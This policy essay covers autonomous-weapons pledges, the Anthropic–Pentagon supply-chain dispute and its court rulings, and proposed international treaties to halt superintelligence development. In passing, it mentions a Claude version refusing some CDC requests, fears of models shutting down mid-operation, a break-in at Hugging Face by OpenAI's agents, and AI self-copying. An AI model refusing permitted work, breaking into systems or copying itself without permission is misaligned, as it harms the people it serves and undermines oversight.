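In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute launched the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Signatories promised that they themselves would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, a commitment that the institute's 2015 letter had not included. They meant the promise as a stopgap until governments passed laws. About 2,400 individuals and more than 150 organisations signed, including Google DeepMind and the Canadian robot maker Clearpath Robotics. Elon Musk and DeepMind's three founders signed personally.

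Nobody checks whether signatories keep the pledge, and it doesn't settle hard cases. A laboratory that publishes a better way to recognise vehicles from the air hasn't obviously broken it, even if an arms maker then uses the method. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. This would break the pledge Musk signed if the swarm, rather than an officer, picks the targets, but outsiders can't tell from a contest entry which of them will.

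Google made its pledge under pressure from its staff. The company had been working on Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. In spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

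The principles had some effect on Google, which withdrew that autumn from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them. But their force came largely from employees whom Google could not easily replace, and the Defense Department was free to use other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became Maven's main software supplier.

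### How developers loosened their rules

In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it had agreed to help Anduril, an arms company, improve defences against drones. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, making an exception to its ban on military use.

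In February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge, defended the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

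Hassabis and Manyika had a serious argument for working with democratic armies, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop the whole clause, since a narrower one could have allowed missile defence and still excluded weapons that choose human targets. Google could also make the change without anyone's consent and, unlike most states that leave a treaty, without giving notice.

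### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had also loosened its terms. By January 2026 it allowed the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to use its Claude models for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute between the two sides began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

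Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet do such work reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The signatories of the 2018 pledge had gone further, saying that nobody should ever delegate the decision to kill to a machine. A company that objects only to the reliability of today's models could drop its limit when the models improve, although Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values.

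On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

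Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

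### The department's argument

In the department's central argument, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", which he said belonged to the president and the American people. This is a good argument because voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. If every supplier wrote its own limits, officers would also have to follow different company rules for each piece of software. A law would apply equally to all suppliers, and nobody would need to ask a company to interpret it.

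The department also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the department, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later appeals ruling, connects this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael concluded that there were "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

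Before the department acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic didn't object to that use of Claude. Anthropic also showed that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems. The department then shifted its argument to future versions, which Anthropic trains and could in theory sabotage. This worry has some basis, because developers shape their models' behaviour in training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

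But the department conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The fear of sabotage is therefore a better argument for testing every supplier's new models, which the department already does, than for blacklisting one supplier. The argument about democratic control doesn't depend on sabotage. It fully justifies buying from another supplier, but not forbidding companies that sell to the army from using Claude for unrelated work, such as a boot supplier's accounting.

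### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a red line against using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company also says it asked the department to offer the same terms to all developers and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

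The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than its red line. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit therefore depends on what the department requires of itself. Its main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the department distinguishes between judgement and control, as American diplomats did in Geneva that March, OpenAI's clause may rule out very little.

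OpenAI maintains that the department must follow the laws and policies of early 2026 even if it later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this appears to be incorrect, based on the published wording and long-standing contract law. The wording supports them, because the only date in the passage on weapons applies to a requirement to test systems before deployment, not to the limit itself.

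OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It keeps the model in the cloud, runs its own safeguards, uses software to flag forbidden uses, and has security-cleared engineers working alongside the department. This could be a stronger check than Anthropic had, because Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and it could not directly see how the department used Claude.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not allow. That is true for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to connected drones. The model and drones together could count as an autonomous weapon under the characterisation that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring might detect such a use, but OpenAI would then have to confront its customer, and Anthropic's troubles began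 in roughly that way.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it stops functioning |
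| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The government may not enforce this designation or the wider bans | The department may exclude Claude from its systems |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She doubted that officials believed their own account of the danger. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

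The appeals court took a broader view of the other law. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that the department can't use old versions of Claude forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

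Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to catch deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's ruling stands, a developer that limits military use of its model risks losing a contract, and the limit can also be used as evidence that the developer is a security risk.

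Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the department's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Claude remains out of the department's systems, but civilian agencies may use it, as may defence contractors for unrelated work.

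### The White House and Congress

The White House has since made its position in the dispute a general policy. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that orders agencies to terminate contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reports that the memorandum allows limited waivers for pressing needs. One reportedly covers the National Security Agency's use of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. A developer can apparently keep some of its limits if the government badly wants its product and no competitor can match it, but few developers will be in that position for long.

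On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules on military AI as part of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene, and the systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, which resembles the scheme that Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

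### Why pledges are weaker here than in the AGI race

AGI developers who promise one another to be careful control the work they are worried about, but a developer that refuses to help build autonomous weapons controls only its own share of the work. The state is the customer and also writes the rules. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. According to evidence the government did not rebut, its full set of measures against the company could have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies would accept a penalty so much larger than the contract, and investors had reason to be nervous because Anthropic was preparing to go public.

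Other suppliers can also take work that one developer refuses, as OpenAI and Palantir did. Individual researchers face the same problem. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular program for detecting objects in images, said in 2020 that he had stopped research on computer vision because he could no longer ignore its military uses. Other researchers released an improved version of YOLO within months.

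Buyers can also arm a product that its maker never meant as a weapon. In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later Chinese soldiers took part in an exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the army.

The main limitation is that arms makers don't need the leading AI developers. Since the 1990s, Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars without an operator choosing the target. It finds radars by their signals, which doesn't require modern AI. A small attack drone can recognise a tank with freely available software on a cheap processor. Models like Claude are more useful for sorting intelligence and planning operations, so even a complete boycott by their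 developers would leave many autonomous weapons unaffected. No major arms manufacturer signed the 2018 pledge, and American developers' promises don't restrain Russian or Chinese developers.

### The chemical industry's example

The history of chemical weapons suggests that an industry can still help bring about a ban. In 1926, American chemical companies helped persuade the Senate not to approve the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of poison gas in war, and the United States did not join it until 1975. But by the late 1980s their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported a complete ban. Industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra in 1989 and endorsed a treaty. Companies also opened plants for trial inspections, which helped negotiators design checks that would protect trade secrets.

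In 1997, when Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention was in doubt, the association lobbied for it. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26.

This support was possible partly because chemical weapons were a negligible part of the companies' business but a threat to their reputation, particularly after Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The same is true to some extent of AI developers, whose customers are mostly civilian, but not of arms companies that sell autonomy as their main product.

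The US government had also largely lost interest in chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the military to destroy most of the old stock, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of what they had. Chemical companies were therefore supporting a policy their government already favoured. AI developers who campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons would be opposing their government, which wants more of these weapons and joined Russia in blocking binding rules in Geneva.

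The trade restrictions gave companies a financial reason to want their country in the convention, and its rules also bound their competitors. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this by restricting exports of drone parts or software to states outside it. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, would probably be one of those states, so the restrictions would hurt the companies whose support the treaty would need.

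Defenders of company limits can reply that these limits may influence future law. Anthropic's refusal turned an obscure contract term into a national dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, and a few months later senators introduced several bills on military AI. The Republican majority on the Armed Services Committee accepted much of a Democratic text. The timing suggests that the dispute helped, although Senator Mark Kelly and others had their own reasons to act and armies were already using more autonomous weapons. A norm is also harder to establish when people disagree on its terms, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

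AI developers could contribute most to the technical design of the rules, as the chemical companies did. They know better than diplomats how their models fail, and could help specify what tests a targeting system must pass and what records it must keep. Anthropic's statement that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous warfare is useful evidence for such rules because the company would profit from selling Claude for that purpose. Developers could help in this way without refusing any contract, which makes retaliation less likely. But their advice would have legal force only if governments adopted it.

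## Could a treaty restrain the race to AGI?

A treaty could bind rival companies through the governments that regulate them, which a company's own promise to be careful can't do. Scholars have proposed AGI treaties since the 2010s, and in 2025 researchers published a complete draft. No such treaty would work without the United States and China. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to talk about AI, open a channel for incidents and accept a few loosely worded principles, but they had not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

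### Early proposals

*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" that every member of the United Nations would ratify. A UN agency would run the world's only AGI project, and states would share the costs and benefits as they do on the International Space Station. The paper treated the campaign against autonomous weapons as a step towards such a treaty and the Asilomar AI Principles as a foundation for it. Its proposal would therefore have states turn the developers' principles into law.

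They doubted that the world was ready for this. As an alternative, they suggested a watchdog agency that could legally stop an unsafe AGI programme in any country, whether a government or a company ran it. They thought states were even less likely to accept such an agency, because it is easier to bring people together to build something than to create a body that forbids things. The history of arms control suggests otherwise, since states have agreed on many prohibitions but few joint projects with military value. The space station never included China, whose participation an AGI project would need most.

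Other early writers had more basic doubts. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) expected governments to take over AGI development eventually and hoped for arms control. But he reported a friend's worry that publicity would only make governments start racing sooner. He also cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

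Tomasik thought the history of arms control gave little reason for optimism. In 1986 the political scientist Ted Greenwood concluded that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and could build at the time. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy cited Seth Baum's argument that an outright ban could make dangerous research more attractive by drawing attention to it, so changing the culture of researchers might work better.

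A treaty also takes time. The Millennium Project, a group that studies the future, told the UN that states might need ten, twenty or more years to create and ratify one on AGI. Such a long timeline is as much a reason to start early as to give up, but in the 2010s few diplomats would have spent years on a technology that most AI researchers thought was far off.

Interest in a treaty grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. That year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favoured an international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants.

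### The calls of 2025

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They left the choice of lines to governments but gave examples, such as bans on AI systems controlling nuclear weapons or copying themselves without permission. A government could accept limits like these and still let its companies keep building more capable AI.

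A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that would not allow that. Its tens of thousands of signatories wanted governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. In its 2017 Asilomar principles, the institute had asked AGI developers only for good conduct, but it now wanted a ban on superintelligence, as it had wanted one on autonomous weapons in its 2015 letter. The statement doesn't mention a treaty, however, or explain who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

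### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) shows what such a prohibition could look like in 15 draft articles, each with a commentary and a list of precedents. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

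**Membership.** The United States and China would join first and form an executive council, in which each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The two would therefore have to bring in nearly every other state. Only members could buy AI chips, which they would use under supervision.

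**Training.** The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that in advance, the rules limit training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
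| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the common threshold of 10²⁶. When the draft appeared, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than that. Anyone who trained above the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent.

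Within 120 days, each treaty member would find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a facility open to inspectors. Someone who secretly kept 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

**Research.** Members would forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. The draft treats this ban as undesirable but necessary. It assumes that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so the limit on training would soon be useless without the research ban. It estimates that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

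If the council suspected a secret project, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Protective Actions could also target countries that had never joined. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

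The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments could control misuse.

The council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the veto by giving both governments all the data that the treaty's technical staff collect and by relying heavily on the governments' own spies. But each government would then have to act on its own suspicions, with no neutral finding to persuade anyone else.

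The draft also became outdated quickly. It said that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so members could let people keep using them. It warned that once models could do this, an agreement would need to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require more invasive checks. A year later, METR guessed that AI was behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is even roughly right, an agreement that allowed unrestricted use of late-2026 models would let AI researchers keep their most productive assistants.

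### Why advocates look to nuclear control

The draft cites one CCW agreement, the protocol on blinding lasers, as an example of a ban that came before the harm. But it describes the protocol's wording as too weak, because it does not stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. A few illegal lasers would not decide a war, whereas in MIRI's view a single superintelligence anywhere could end humanity. A treaty against superintelligence would have to cover development as well as use, and reach states that refuse to sign.

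The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectors and works by consensus. Nuclear agreements have often begun with two rivals that distrusted each other and checked each other's weapons, which is closer to the position of the United States and China. Nuclear inspectors can count uranium and plutonium, and the nearest equivalent for AI is chips.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at nuclear control was even more ambitious than the MIRI draft. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a group of American officials and scientists concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop states from diverting material from civilian plants to weapons. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The MIRI draft uses similar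 reasoning when it treats all unauthorised large training runs as attempts to build superintelligence.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN that June. He added that violators should face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union answered within days that states should ban and destroy the weapons first and arrange controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. Each side proposed the order of steps that favoured it. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had both the bombs and the knowledge to make them. If the Americans had accepted the Soviet proposal, they would have disarmed without knowing what the Soviets were building. The UN's atomic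 energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

An AGI treaty would avoid part of this problem if states agreed to it before anyone had superintelligence, because nobody would have a finished weapon to surrender. But the United States would still give up its lead, as the MIRI researchers concede, and China would have to show a rival where its data centres are before it could be sure the rival had stopped. The researchers therefore suggest starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and confidential exchanges of information, and adding limits only later. Arms control between the superpowers grew in roughly this way, but it took decades.

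### Technology in return for restraint

States later settled for a more modest bargain. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The treaty has 191 parties.

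In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) notes that about 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons but only nine have. It attributes this partly to civilian assistance, which seems to have helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without nuclear weapons, and partly to alliances, since a state under American protection has less need for its own bomb. The bargain has sometimes failed. India, which never joined the NPT, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq, which had joined, hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in 1991.

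Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to find out whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. In the model, a leader and a laggard do research over many periods, and whoever first reaches "transformative" AI gains a large advantage. New technologies sometimes cause accidents that harm both. The leader can offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race:

1. If the leader offers a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.
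2. If the leader offers regular payments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses.
3. If the leader shares some of its discoveries, the laggard keeps up well enough to resume the race whenever the leader breaks the deal. The leader therefore has a lasting reason to keep it.

This bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between them is moderate. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to keep racing, and one that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get an offer.

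Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by a year at most. That might put the two countries in the range where a bargain is possible, though nobody has measured that range. The American government has instead moved away from sharing technology by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Useful applications of AI are also harder to separate from AGI development than nuclear power is from nuclear weapons. A power station can run on uranium that is far too weakly enriched for a bomb, but methods that help a model design medicines may also help it do AI research, so whatever the leader shared could speed up the race it was trying to prevent.

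### How well does the treaty model fit?

Negotiators would first have to define what they were restricting. AGI has no agreed definition, and companies that say they are building it describe it differently. Negotiators could write a treaty that limits compute instead, but the limit would prohibit many harmless models and could miss a dangerous one as methods improve.

AGI also has far greater civilian value than any weapon that states have banned. Nobody lost a medicine or a job when states gave up blinding lasers. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and would encourage research on narrow uses such as drug discovery, but it would end the work on which the leading companies have staked their futures. The draft acknowledges the lost benefits and the cost to industry and financial markets. A government would accept these losses only if it believed the danger was both large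 and near.

Private companies do most of the work on AGI, but this is a smaller difficulty, because states have often used treaties to restrain industries. After the United States joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to enforce it. However, the makers of those chemicals could sell substitutes, while a company whose purpose is to build AGI has no obvious substitute to sell.

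The lack of victims is still a problem for campaigners. Even nuclear diplomacy, their preferred model, followed the destruction of two cities and, in the case of the NPT, the Cuban missile crisis. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents alarmed developers, but it is unlikely to move the public as Hiroshima did. Campaigners answer that waiting for a disaster makes no sense if nobody would survive the first one. Their argument is logically sound, but governments have rarely accepted expensive restrictions based on a prediction.

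Other features of AGI make a treaty easier. Only a handful of companies in two countries build the most capable AI, whereas a weapons ban has to restrain dozens of armies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Taiwan is not a UN member and could not easily sign a treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States, which sets a precedent for including it. These advantages may not last, because China is building its own chip industry.

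The danger of losing control could also give rivals a common interest. In an ordinary arms race the winner is better off, but a country that built a superintelligence it couldn't control would destroy itself along with its enemies. How far this helps depends on what leaders believe, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a government assigns a value of 1 to building superintelligence first and safely, 0.2 to a rival's doing so, 0.5 to a lasting halt on both sides and 0 to a disaster. The rivals are evenly matched, and the first superintelligence causes a disaster with probability p, whoever builds it. Racing is then worth 0.6(1 − p), and secretly cheating on a halt, which would guarantee victory, is worth 1 − p:

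| Chance of disaster | What each government wants |
|---|---|
| Below about 17% | To race |
| Between 17% and 50% | A halt on both sides, though it would cheat if it could do so unnoticed |
| Above 50% | A halt, with no wish to cheat |

Verification matters most in the middle range. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop, since they strictly regulate far smaller risks. In this example, a 10% chance is too low, but it would be enough if the government valued the halt at 0.55 instead of 0.5. Small differences in what leaders believe or want could therefore decide whether a treaty is possible.

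### Would a treaty bind only the honest?

The officers at West Point feared that if their country held back, a less scrupulous one would build advanced AI first. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows the fear is reasonable. The MIRI draft addresses this fear with overlapping checks on chips, data centres and people, backed by the threat of force. The draft also mentions a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

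These measures would probably work against a large project like those of 2025, which needed thousands of chips and many specialists. They would work less well against a small team with a much more efficient method, and the paper acknowledges that verifying a research ban would be complex and sensitive. A country that cheated would also gain more than under most arms treaties, because if it secretly built a superintelligence it could control, it might never be punished. Governments that complied would have to judge whether a treaty with some undetected cheating was still safer than an open race. It could well be, since a hidden project would be smaller and slower than one backed by a whole industry.

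Threats of force are most credible against weak countries. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which the draft cites as a precedent. Nobody could bomb American or Chinese data centres without risking nuclear war. The draft asks members not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but a government whose data centre had just been destroyed probably would.

### Who would hold the power?

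A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give its enforcers great power over everyone else's computing. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would decide which large models anyone may train, which methods are legal and who may buy chips. Inspectors would question researchers about their work. India has refused for decades to join the NPT because the treaty lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to others, and it might object to an AI council controlled by two countries for similar reasons. Citizens of democracies could also object to giving an authoritarian government a veto over their research.

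The draft responds that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. It would also limit what inspectors may see and let more countries join the council. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but a system for monitoring researchers could outlast the emergency that justified it. To prevent this, the draft lists conditions for lifting the restrictions, although the council would judge whether they had been met.

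### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limited the development of AGI. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to make sure their use of AI respects human rights and democracy, but does not limit AI capabilities. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both cover only civilian AI and have no power to make rules.

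The American government has been openly hostile to stronger international institutions. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China has been friendlier to such bodies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The partnerships help China spread its technology and influence but don't require its companies to slow down.

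The two governments have made more progress with each other:

| Date | What the United States and China agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either could check the other |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents | What counts as an incident and who must report it |
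| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI, and human control of major military decisions | What the guardrails are and how human control would work |

The September agreement came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which are almost identical. The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The only important difference is that the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council called it AI.

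The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue," is misleading because the dialogue is about AI in general. President Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The name therefore doesn't show that either government is considering the prohibition that the 2025 signatories wanted.

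The two presidents also seem to disagree about the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If Trump means what he says, his government belongs in the first row of the made-up example, where a halt has no appeal. Xi's phrase is equally compatible with a treaty and with building AGI as fast as possible under Communist Party control.

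Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase familiar from nuclear arms control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government explained how it would do so. That same week in Geneva, the United States was opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons, so it was apparently willing to endorse human control as a principle between two leaders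 but not as law.

Optimists can point out that a joint declaration by heads of state and a secure channel are among the first steps in the MIRI researchers' plan. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised to speed up work on communications for military crises. But an exchange of views is much less than the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had asked for, which was help in building the tools for a slowdown.

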